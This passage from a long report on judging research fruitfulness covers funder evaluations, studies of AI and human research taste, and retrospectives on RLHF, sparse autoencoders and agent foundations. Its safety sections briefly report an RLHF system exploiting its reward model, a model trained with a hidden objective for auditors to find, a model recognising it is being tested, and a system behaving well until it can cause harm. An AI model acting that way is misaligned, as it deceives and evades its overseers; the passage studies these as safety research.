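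Critics, including Richard Smith in the *British Medical Journal* in 1987, have mostly objected to how Comroe and Dripps chose and classified the papers. In 2003 Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason reassessed the study and concluded that its method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They instead followed citations back from advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, and classified between 2% and 21% of the underlying research as basic. Their result is a good reason not to apply the figure of 41% to medicine in general, but it doesn't refute that figure, because newborn care may depend less on basic research than heart surgery does.

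Repeatable results would not be enough to show that a method is sound either. Two of Hindsight's teams separately studied the same torpedo. The team that examined more events included about 90% of the other team's, and their results for funding sources and costs were almost the same. However, both teams used the same definitions and looked back no further than 1945, so their agreement is not evidence that the definitions or the cutoff were good choices.

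### Starting from the grant

Many evaluators now start from a grant and work forward. A common guide is the Payback framework, which Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney developed at Brunel University in the 1990s for health research. It sorts the results of research into five categories:

- **Knowledge**, such as papers.
- **Benefits to future research**, such as trained researchers, new methods and better-chosen questions.
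- **Benefits to policy and product development**, such as a study that changes a treatment guideline.
- **Health benefits**, including cheaper or fairer care.
- **Wider economic benefits**, such as sales of a new product or fewer days lost to illness.

The category closest to fruitfulness is benefits to future research. The framework also divides a project's history into stages, from the choice of topic to the final effects on patients. An evaluator can therefore record how far a project got, even if it never changed anyone's treatment.

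RAND Europe, a research institute, and its partners used the framework in Project Retrosight. They wrote detailed histories of 29 grants for heart and stroke research, awarded in Australia, Canada and the UK between 1989 and 1993. A panel then scored each history in the five categories. Clinical research had more effect outside academia than basic research did. A few projects produced most of the economic benefits. Projects that added more to academic knowledge did not tend to have more effect outside academia.

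These results are more useful than a list of successes, because the researchers began with grants and could include ones that led to little. But they followed the grants for at most about 20 years, which puts basic research at the same disadvantage as in Hindsight. And if a few projects produce most of the benefits, a sample of 29 could easily miss them.

The largest collection of such histories comes from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's periodic assessment of university research, which helps determine how the government divides about £2 billion a year. In 2021, impact case studies made up 25% of the assessment, and universities submitted more than 6,000 of them. Each describes a benefit outside academia and the research that led to it, which must date from 2000 or later. Panels score the benefit's reach and significance.

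The case studies show in detail how research gets used, but they are not a representative sample of research. Each university submits its best examples and has money at stake in how persuasive they are. The case studies also exclude effects on other academic research, which the assessors consider elsewhere, so a theorem that opened a new field of mathematics but had no use outside academia would not qualify. This exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to reward practical benefits, but it leaves out much of what makes a question fruitful.

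### What one evaluation could establish

The *Newton Fund Evaluation*, which the UK government published in May 2026, illustrates what a government can learn about a large programme. The fund spent £642 million between 2014 and 2023 on research partnerships between the UK and 16 middle-income countries. The evaluation was "theory-based", meaning that the evaluators compared what happened with the fund's own account of how its grants should lead to benefits. They sampled projects to reflect the variety of countries, subjects and funding agencies.

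The evaluators found that the fund had helped train researchers, especially those early in their careers, and had strengthened research institutions. It had achieved little so far in policy or commerce. Several projects had shown that an invention could work, but grants typically lasted only two or three years and included little money for finding users. The evaluators could not tell whether the fund was on track to meet its policy or commercial goals by its 15th year.

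These findings are useful, particularly those about the short grants. A funder can interview people, document what they produced and often learn why they stopped. But projects chosen for their variety can't show how often projects succeeded across the whole fund. The policy successes also tended to come from teams that had already worked together and were building on earlier research, so they might have succeeded without the fund.

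The evaluators nevertheless judged the fund good value for money on the data available. They also reported that gaps in the data limited what they could say about its results, and that the fund began without a framework for assessing value for money. Their judgement may be right, but it would be hard to check whether spending the same money differently would have done more.

### From past successes to new choices

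An accurate history of successes can still mislead someone choosing new research questions. Suppose a funder supported 1,000 projects with a practical goal and 20 without one, and that 100 of the first group and four of the second contributed to a useful technology. Someone tracing the technology's origins would find that only about 4% of the contributing projects had no practical goal. But 20% of the projects without a practical goal contributed, compared with 10% of those with one. The funder needs these success rates to choose new projects, and can't calculate them from a history of successes alone.

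Hindsight's leaders made a rough adjustment of this kind for the source of funding. The Defense Department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology in the period, while industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion. If all this money had been equally useful to weapon designers, the department would have paid for about 60% of the events. It had paid for about 95%, directly or indirectly. This suggests that, as expected, defence research was more useful per dollar to weapon designers than other research was. The comparison doesn't count the benefits of the other research outside defence.

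Looking only at successes can also make a risky strategy seem wise. Hindsight's teams studied several important scientific contributions that did not come from the recognised experts of the time. In each case, other specialists had disagreed with the approach, and the scientist broke away and found new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field should have several sources of funding. This advice may be good, but nobody counted the scientists who broke away and were wrong. If there were hundreds, backing such people could be a poor use of money.

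The project had no comparison group, and its leaders argued that failures are extremely difficult to define. Their example was the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced a lot of useful technology. An evaluator who listed Navaho as a failed weapon would miss its value. Someone who studied only working weapons might find Navaho's contributions but wouldn't learn how many other cancelled projects had produced nothing useful.

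It is also hard to divide credit among research events. A typical weapon in the study depended on 100 to 200 events, few of which would have achieved much alone. Suppose a missile is useless without both a new guidance system and a new fuel. If the research on each is credited with all the value that would be lost without it, the missile's value is counted twice. Dividing the credit equally avoids this, but there is no particular reason to think that equal shares are right. More than 80% of Hindsight's events had also been used in more than one weapon. The project was supposed to produce a measure of the return on research spending, but its leaders never managed to construct one.

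Finally, someone else might have done the work without the funding. Hindsight's teams accepted some claims to an invention even when they doubted that the group had been first. This was sensible for a study of how to manage research, since a group that believes its idea is new will behave much the same whether or not it is. But it's a serious flaw in an estimate of what the money bought, because an idea that others already had may have been available without the funding.

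Comparing results with an earlier year doesn't show how much of the change the funding caused. UKRI's *Evaluation of the UK Research Partnership Investment Fund* covers a scheme that has awarded £1 billion for university research facilities. Universities reported commercialising 9.7 times as many research outputs as in the year of their award. The new facilities probably caused some of this increase, but industry and charities also put in money, and some of the researchers who moved in might have produced similar work elsewhere.

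### Following the rejected questions too

A funder could avoid many of these problems by keeping a record of every question that applicants propose. Before deciding which to fund, it would write down what each answer is expected to make possible, who would use it, how likely this is and by when. It would follow both the funded and the rejected questions for 20 years or more, checking at fixed intervals. Its staff could find later work through citations and patents, and interview the people who had used the answers.

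A funder could see how much happens without its money by also tracking the questions it rejected. Suppose 60% of the questions it funded led to further work within ten years, but so did 40% of similar questions it rejected. Someone who looked only at the funded projects would credit the grants with the full 60%, although the grants raised the rate by only 20 percentage points. Tracking rejected questions would also show how much grants speed up research. If other people usually answer those questions two years later than a grantee would have, a typical grant makes the answer arrive only two years sooner.

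The comparison is fair only if the funded and rejected proposals were about equally promising. A funder could compare proposals just above and below its funding line, or use a partial lottery. It should define success in advance and, where possible, have the later work judged by people who don't know which questions it funded. Rejected applicants have little reason to reply, so the funder may need to pay them.

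The main difficulty is that a single funder rarely has enough projects to compare. The AI Security Institute's first round, for instance, had only 60 funded projects and 41 that were shortlisted but rejected. Even if the true success rates were 60% for funded projects and 40% for rejected ones, comparing the two groups would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Several funders would have to keep their records in the same form and combine them. They would still learn nothing about questions that nobody proposed, including those that researchers held back because they expected a rejection.

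## How well do researchers and AI models predict which ideas will work out?

A funder that followed its rejected questions for 20 years would learn a lot about its own judgement. Because that takes so long, researchers have run quicker tests, in which people or AI models make predictions that can be checked within months. Many of the recent tests are about research taste, the skill of judging, before anyone knows the outcome, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

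Depending on the test, forecasters have to predict the result of a particular experiment, how good an idea will look once someone has carried it out, how often later papers will cite it, or whether experienced researchers would prefer it to another idea. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another. In 1958 a chemist could have predicted that Hummers and Offeman's method for making graphite oxide would work, but not that it would become popular half a century later. None of the four is the same as fruitfulness, so a good score on any of them is only indirect evidence that someone can recognise a fruitful question.

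### Predicting an experiment's result

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published one of the best-known tests of expert forecasts in 2018. They paid online workers to press two keys as often as they could for ten minutes, and varied the payment or encouragement. They asked 208 academics to forecast the results of 15 of these variations. The average of the forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Academics with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate than the others. The academics predicted the numbers better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the variations, which is closer to what a funder has to do.

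In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists and language models two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models were right about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%. But recognising a result is easier than forecasting one that nobody has written down.

Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, had AI models forecast the results of experiments they had designed. Kanke gave six leading models seven papers on language processing that had come out only weeks or months earlier. Each model proposed five cheap experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. It set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. Another AI system tried to run all 415 experiments, including those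 ranked last, and 412 produced a result.

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The models scored 0.192. A forecaster who knew only how often the experiments on the other six papers had passed would have scored 0.240, so the models' error was a fifth lower.

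A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the descriptions of the five experiments, forecast the results about as well as the copy that had designed the experiments. The designer's score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Designing the experiments and searching the literature gave the models no measurable advantage in predicting the results. Averaging the forecasts of six fresh copies improved the score, lowering it to 0.179. DellaVigna and Pope found the same benefit from averaging people's forecasts.

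Whether a prediction succeeds can also depend on where its threshold is set. The models proposed four experiments to test whether a language model's own mistakes harm its output more than random errors of the same size. All four results supported the idea, but three proposals had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A funder that counted passes would therefore reward applicants for setting low thresholds. Half of the technically sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

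An accurate forecast of an experiment's result also doesn't make the experiment worth doing. If a researcher is justifiably 95% sure of a result, they will usually learn very little from the experiment. Forecasts are most useful for finding experiments whose results are hard to predict, but a funder would still have to judge which of those results matter.

### Ideas that looked good before anyone tried them

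Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether ideas that impress reviewers still impress them after someone has carried them out. They took ideas from their earlier study, in which 49 researchers and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed ideas about language models. Reviewers had rated the AI's ideas higher without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

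Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry the ideas out. The researchers chose topics they knew but received a random idea from those topics, so they couldn't pick the best ones. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI one. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers read the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews.

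| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. They scored clearly higher than the human ideas before the experiments and slightly lower afterwards. It's less certain that the human ideas were better by the end. The difference is statistically significant on most measures if all 181 reviews count as separate evidence, but not if each project counts once. The second method is fairer, because several reviews of one paper are not independent evidence about whether humans or AI produce better ideas.

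Neither group of papers scored well. An overall score of 4 meant that a paper was acceptable but that a major conference should reject it, and a 3 meant a clear rejection. The overall score of the human ideas also fell by 0.6 points, so the second group of reviewers may simply have been stricter about finished papers.

Si and colleagues looked into why the AI ideas' scores fell so far. Some ideas had called for work that was too expensive. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used another AI model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human ratings. But this happened to only six AI ideas, and leaving them out didn't change the result.

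A more general reason is that the first reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that success was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had mostly overlooked. This suggests that funders could improve reviews by asking for the probability that a method will work separately from how valuable it would be if it did.

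The more important result for fruitfulness is that proposals' scores were only weakly related to the scores of the papers they became. The correlation between overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between excitement scores for AI ideas was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended, if anything, to become the less exciting papers.

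These figures are very imprecise because there were so few projects. For the human ideas' overall scores, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.32 to 0.57 for the correlation, so reviewers might have predicted the results moderately well or not at all. Noise in the scores also weakens any correlation. If each set of average scores had a reliability of 0.5, near the bottom of the range that Hesselberg and colleagues found for grant applications, the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if every idea's true quality had stayed the same. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that reviewers overrated this AI system's ideas than that they can't judge ideas at all.

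It also covers only new ways of prompting language models, chosen because one person could test them in three months. The AI model dates from 2024, and newer models may propose better ideas. But the main warning applies to any model. Anyone who trains or selects an AI system on reviewers' first impressions may get ideas that impress reviewers at first but don't work out.

### Choosing among experiments that all took place

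Kanke's study of AI-designed experiments tests choices as well as scores. Every experiment was run, so Kanke could compare a model's first choice with the four it had ranked lower, which grant studies can seldom do. Three AI auditors examined the results and ranked each set of five by research value.

The models' first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick. Always picking the experiment the model had written first did almost as well, at 3 percentage points worse (95% interval from 8 points better to 15 points worse). The models picked the experiment they had written first in 47% of sets, so much of their ranking may reflect the order of their own list rather than taste.

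The experiments the models wrote first also tended to be the obvious ones. Kanke had asked each model, given only the paper, to list ten natural follow-ups. Of the experiments written first, 61% were on one of these lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. First choices also passed their threshold more often than last choices (47% compared with 29%). The models therefore seem to have favoured experiments that were likely to succeed. That preference is reasonable for someone who needs a result, but it is a poor way to find a question that will make a lot of new research possible.

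The auditors may have had the same preference. They ranked the experiments after seeing the results, and tended to favour those that had passed, mostly because the evidence was clearer. All three auditors were AI models, and two of them had also proposed experiments. A human panel might have valued the experiments differently, and Kanke had no human researchers to compare with.

The models did better at proposing experiments than at choosing between them. The auditors and two further AI judges found 194 of the 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few other researchers would have thought of. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two-thirds of all the experiments that did this. They also set stricter thresholds, which their experiments passed less often, so comparing models by success rate would have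 undervalued these two.

Ranking may not matter much at this scale. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 when a model worked alone and $24 when it worked as a team. A researcher with a day's budget could run all five and keep whichever gave the most interesting result. Choosing matters more when an experiment takes months or needs an expensive instrument. Kanke's models had also been told that their rankings would not decide anything, and they might have reasoned more carefully if only the first choice had gone ahead.

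### Learning to predict citations

Citation counts are the easiest target for training an AI model, because there are millions of examples. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had far more citations. This matching stops a model from doing well just by favoring the fields and years with the highest counts.

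The model receives the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It does this several times for each pair. Training then makes reasoning that led to the right answer more likely and other reasoning less likely. In one example, the model compared a paper on a training algorithm with one on generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm paper, reasoning that methods for preparing data change quickly while good algorithms stay useful for longer.

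Tong and colleagues show the model each pair of papers twice, once in each order, and count an answer as correct only if the model picks the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of a medium-sized model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training data. Training also improved its predictions of reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference and of how much attention papers got online. The improvement remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher, so the model hadn't merely learned to recognise famous names.

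But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% even without this training, so a strong general model can apparently already judge fairly well which papers scientists cite more. The pairs are also easier than most real choices, because Tong and colleagues included only papers with clearly different citation counts, while a funder usually has to choose between proposals that both look good.

More importantly, an abstract describes finished research. It usually reports the findings, and researchers have already dropped many of the projects that failed. The model is therefore predicting how popular a successful piece of work will be, not whether an idea will succeed. Si and colleagues' reviewers had trouble predicting whether ideas would succeed, and this experiment doesn't show that the model would do better.

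The 2025 papers also had less than two years to collect citations. Highly novel papers tend to gain citations slowly at first, so a model trained on early counts could learn to avoid them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling how citations build up over time.

They also used the trained judge to train a second model, which read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. The judge compared the ideas in pairs, and training favoured those that won most often. Three other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out any of the ideas. Si and colleagues' AI ideas had also won a comparison before they were tested, but lost their lead once people ran the experiments.

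### Proposing what researchers will do next

*IDEATASTE* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on a harder task than choosing between two existing papers. The models had to propose research like what people later published. They had access to the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas, including code generation and automated research. Zhong and colleagues compared the six models' more than 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

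Zhong and colleagues measured how much the reference lists of the proposals and the papers overlapped. They also broke each idea into five parts (the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan) and used another AI model to check which parts matched. A match on an unusual part counted for more, since many papers share a motivation but few share a plan. As a baseline, they measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another.

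On average, the AI proposals reached 26% of this human level for references and 18% for ideas. They matched the problems people were working on much more often than the solutions. When Llama 4 Scout, an older model, wrote freely about machine-learning systems, its proposals matched the problem in 7% of the 2026 papers and the approach in fewer than 1%. The papers matched one another's problems 28% of the time and approaches 4% of the time. In one area, Zhong and colleagues also checked which tasks and methods the proposals covered. The proposals included nearly all the common ones but combined them differently from the way people did.

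Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was made. Zhong and colleagues looked for a match to each of the 5,188 papers on machine-learning systems among only 300 AI proposals at a time, but for the human standard they looked among all the other papers. When they enlarged some of the sets until there were as many proposals as papers, the match improved slowly and levelled off well below the human standard, so the difference in numbers explains only a little of the gap. Researchers writing in 2026 could also respond to one another's work and to new AI models as they came out, while the AI proposals could draw only on literature from before 2026. If a discovery in January sent a hundred groups in the same direction, their papers would match one another, but no AI proposal could be expected to match them.

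It is also unclear whether matching other researchers' ideas is a good sign, because across the six models it was no guide to how highly reviewers rated a model's proposals. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which. Llama 4 Scout had matched the most human ideas, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, and its proposals got the highest rating of any model's, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the human papers.

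The reviewers expected the AI proposals to fail more often, rating their chance of success at 50.4 out of 100, compared with 70.7 for the human papers. They gave their lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities. That may be right, but the reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, and some may have given them lower ratings for that reason. The ideas in the human papers had also already held up in experiments, whereas nobody had tested the proposals. Zhong and colleagues tested none of the strongest models available in late 2026, so their figures probably understate what AI can now do.

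In the citation-trained and community-based tests, AI models could usually tell which of two papers would be more popular but rarely came up with the ideas that researchers pursued. These findings can both be true, since people who recognise a good experiment often could not have designed it. An AI model may therefore be more useful for sorting many existing proposals than for adding new ones, if the aim is to find what researchers will like.

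### Agreeing with AI safety researchers

AI alignment has few finished projects to learn from and often no agreed sign of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether AI models could predict the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. The study began with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have motivated these proposals, then used those and some further questions to write 135 new proposals.

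Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each group of three proposals. They recorded how confident they were, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not joined that discussion.

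| Preferences included | Comparisons | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 apart | under 20 | 83% |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Before anyone filtered the data, the researchers agreed about which proposal was better hardly more often than that, and discussion didn't help. It seemed to help only where a researcher was strongly confident, but with so few comparisons, that increase from 59% to 68% could easily be chance. In the study by Pier and colleagues, discussion didn't bring separate grant panels closer to agreement either.

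The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, each scored at least 2 points apart by a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. For many pairs, no single person in the other group had read both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared a score for each proposal from that group. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

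This kind of filtering is sensible for a test, since nobody can mark a model against answers that experts don't share. But it means that the 77% measures how well researchers agree on pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because someone had a clear and confident preference, not how well they agree about proposals in general. A funder's hard decisions are mostly about pairs like those the filtering removes.

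The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others scored close to chance. Even the 60% could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would typically score about the same. Some results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and rose by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

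These figures imply that Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. In those pairs both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This looks like a fault in how the models approached the task, which may be fixable without improving their judgement about research.

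Both the researchers and the models may also have had too little time or information to judge the proposals well. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models wrote little and could not search the web. This is a fair criticism. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements in the discussions to someone misreading a proposal and another 9% to someone not knowing about relevant earlier work. More time would presumably have prevented many of these.

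Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This could be because the models have poor judgement about safety research, or equally because the preferences are too particular to the people who expressed them. The 92 pairs are too few to tell which. Either way, the result gives little support for delegating the choice of alignment questions to AI.

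### Agreement is not evidence of being right

Nobody has carried out the proposals in this test, so there is no way to know whether the researchers preferred the better ones. A model that scored 100% would have learned to predict the preferences of ten researchers. That would be very useful if they are right, but experts can agree and be wrong. Most geologists once rejected continental drift, and a test based on their preferences would have given lower scores to people who favored the theory.

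Agreement between judges is especially weak evidence that they are right when they have learned from the same sources, because they may make the same mistakes. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, where people tend to read the same papers and hear the same arguments. Similarly, Kanke found that AI models' rankings agreed more with those of models from the same company than with those of models from other companies.

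Disagreement can be more informative, because it sometimes shows what an experiment could settle. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts that experiments could test, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. More data would not resolve these, because people can agree about what will happen and still want different things from research.

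Testing the researchers' preferences would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and having people judge the results without knowing which one the researchers had preferred. The fellowship's own projects last four months, need one or two people, and can spend up to $15,000 a month on computing. At that rate, all 50 proposals in the test would cost up to $3 million in computing and take between 17 and 33 years of researchers' time. That is expensive for a test of ten people's judgment, though AI agents might do much of the work for less. A funder could start with ten pairs, including five on which the researchers had disagreed, but a sample that small could reveal only a very large difference. It would also show only the results after four months, and a fruitful question may need much longer to produce useful results.

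## Which alignment agendas have proved fruitful so far?

Nobody has carried out the proposals in *TASTE*, but some alignment agendas are old enough to have a track record. Four that have turned out very differently are learning from human feedback, sparse autoencoders, agent foundations and emergent misalignment. For each, we can ask what researchers wanted to know, what they expected, who later used the work, and which result changed people's minds.

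### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Someone has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard for a task like cleaning a table, although most people can tell when a table is clean. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind asked whether people's judgements could replace the formula in complex tasks. Researchers had been training systems on human scores since at least 2008, according to RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, but in much simpler settings.

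Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a total score, *R*:

chance of preferring clip 1 = exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If the clips score 2 and 1, for example, the network predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. The system is then trained to get the highest predicted score, and people compare clips of its new behaviour. Without these new comparisons, the system can learn to exploit the network's mistakes. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgements. People had to look at less than 1% of what the systems did.

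Paul Christiano never expected simple versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be enough for very capable AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he recalls expecting difficulties because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He was interested in more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong once it worked.

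He planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but it took about two and a half times as long as he had hoped. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. This result probably did the most to change opinion. ChatGPT followed later that year, and DeepMind and Anthropic trained their own assistants with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had thought the method was too easy to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

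The main complaint against the method is that its success sped up AI capabilities. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Christiano's post, estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT mattered because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

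*What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, sides with Habryka. It points out that the larger model in the InstructGPT comparison had already learned from good examples, so human feedback must have added something. It also cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which was not trained with human feedback and gave some unhinged answers. This is good evidence that feedback improved the answers, but weaker evidence that it made ChatGPT popular, since a free and simple website might have attracted millions of people even with a slightly worse model.

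Christiano also doubts that the work made much difference to whether companies adopted the method. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says the team that built ChatGPT would have used human feedback or something equally good anyway. If he is right, the 2017 paper deserves less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for the alignment research that later used the method. Habryka remembers the earlier debates differently. By his account, people working on human feedback said the work might well not happen without them, and defended it mainly by denying that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI products.

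The ambitious methods that were supposed to follow have had much less influence. Christiano concedes in the same comment that most follow-up work didn't work that well for GPT-3. *What just happened?* puts it more strongly: "To a first approximation, this next thing never came." Companies haven't adopted these methods and have instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. Researchers have kept working on the methods, though, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists five works on debate from that year alone.

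### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the inside of a language model look at its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads each word. A single number may be high for several unrelated topics, so it means little on its own. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own pattern across many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover these patterns. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and describes each list of activations as a combination of only a few of them. Training minimises:

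‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × Σ|*fᵢ*|

*x* is the list of activations, *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the weight of this second penalty.

Researchers wanted to know whether these features matched concepts that a person would recognise. They hoped to use the features to understand how a model reaches its answers, and eventually to catch it deceiving people. In May 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Two months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders that anyone could use.

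The same Google DeepMind team announced a change in priorities in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had tested whether an autoencoder's features could help detect harmful requests, including requests unlike the training examples. A simple classifier using the raw activations did better than classifiers using those features. The team kept using autoencoders for some purposes but no longer made improving them a priority. Later that year it set out a "pragmatic vision" for interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) that favoured working directly on safety problems over trying to reverse-engineer a whole model.

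The result is a strong argument against using autoencoders where a simple classifier will do, but a weaker one against using them for discovery. Training a classifier requires knowing what to look for and having examples of it, while an autoencoder can find a pattern that nobody had thought of. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using autoencoders alongside other methods.

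Interpretability researchers have also moved on to other tools. In May 2026 Anthropic described "natural language autoencoders", which turn activations into readable text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real conversations. This finding is useful to anyone who relies on safety tests. It supports the broader agenda of looking inside models, but doesn't show that sparse autoencoders were the right way to do it.

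### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, turned to mathematical research in 2013. Its agenda, agent foundations, studies idealised agents. For example, its researchers asked how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, and how to design one that would let people correct it or shut it down. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares, who led the institute, described the guiding question in 2015 as what people would still be unable to solve if the alignment problem were much simpler.

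MIRI's researchers hoped to become less confused about what an aligned agent would be, because they thought people would need that understanding before they could build one safely. They did not promise quick applications. In a 2018 dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, repeatedly warned readers not to draw direct links between its research and possible uses.

The best-known result is logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple trading programs bet on mathematical statements, and it sets the prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, it can assign high probability to a pattern in mathematics long before anyone proves it. This was progress on an old question, but AI companies do not train their models this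 way.

The agenda's most widely used product may be the concept of corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which is otherwise very critical of abstract arguments about alignment, credits early conceptual work with this "useful notion". Someone who discusses corrigibility today may never cite MIRI's papers.

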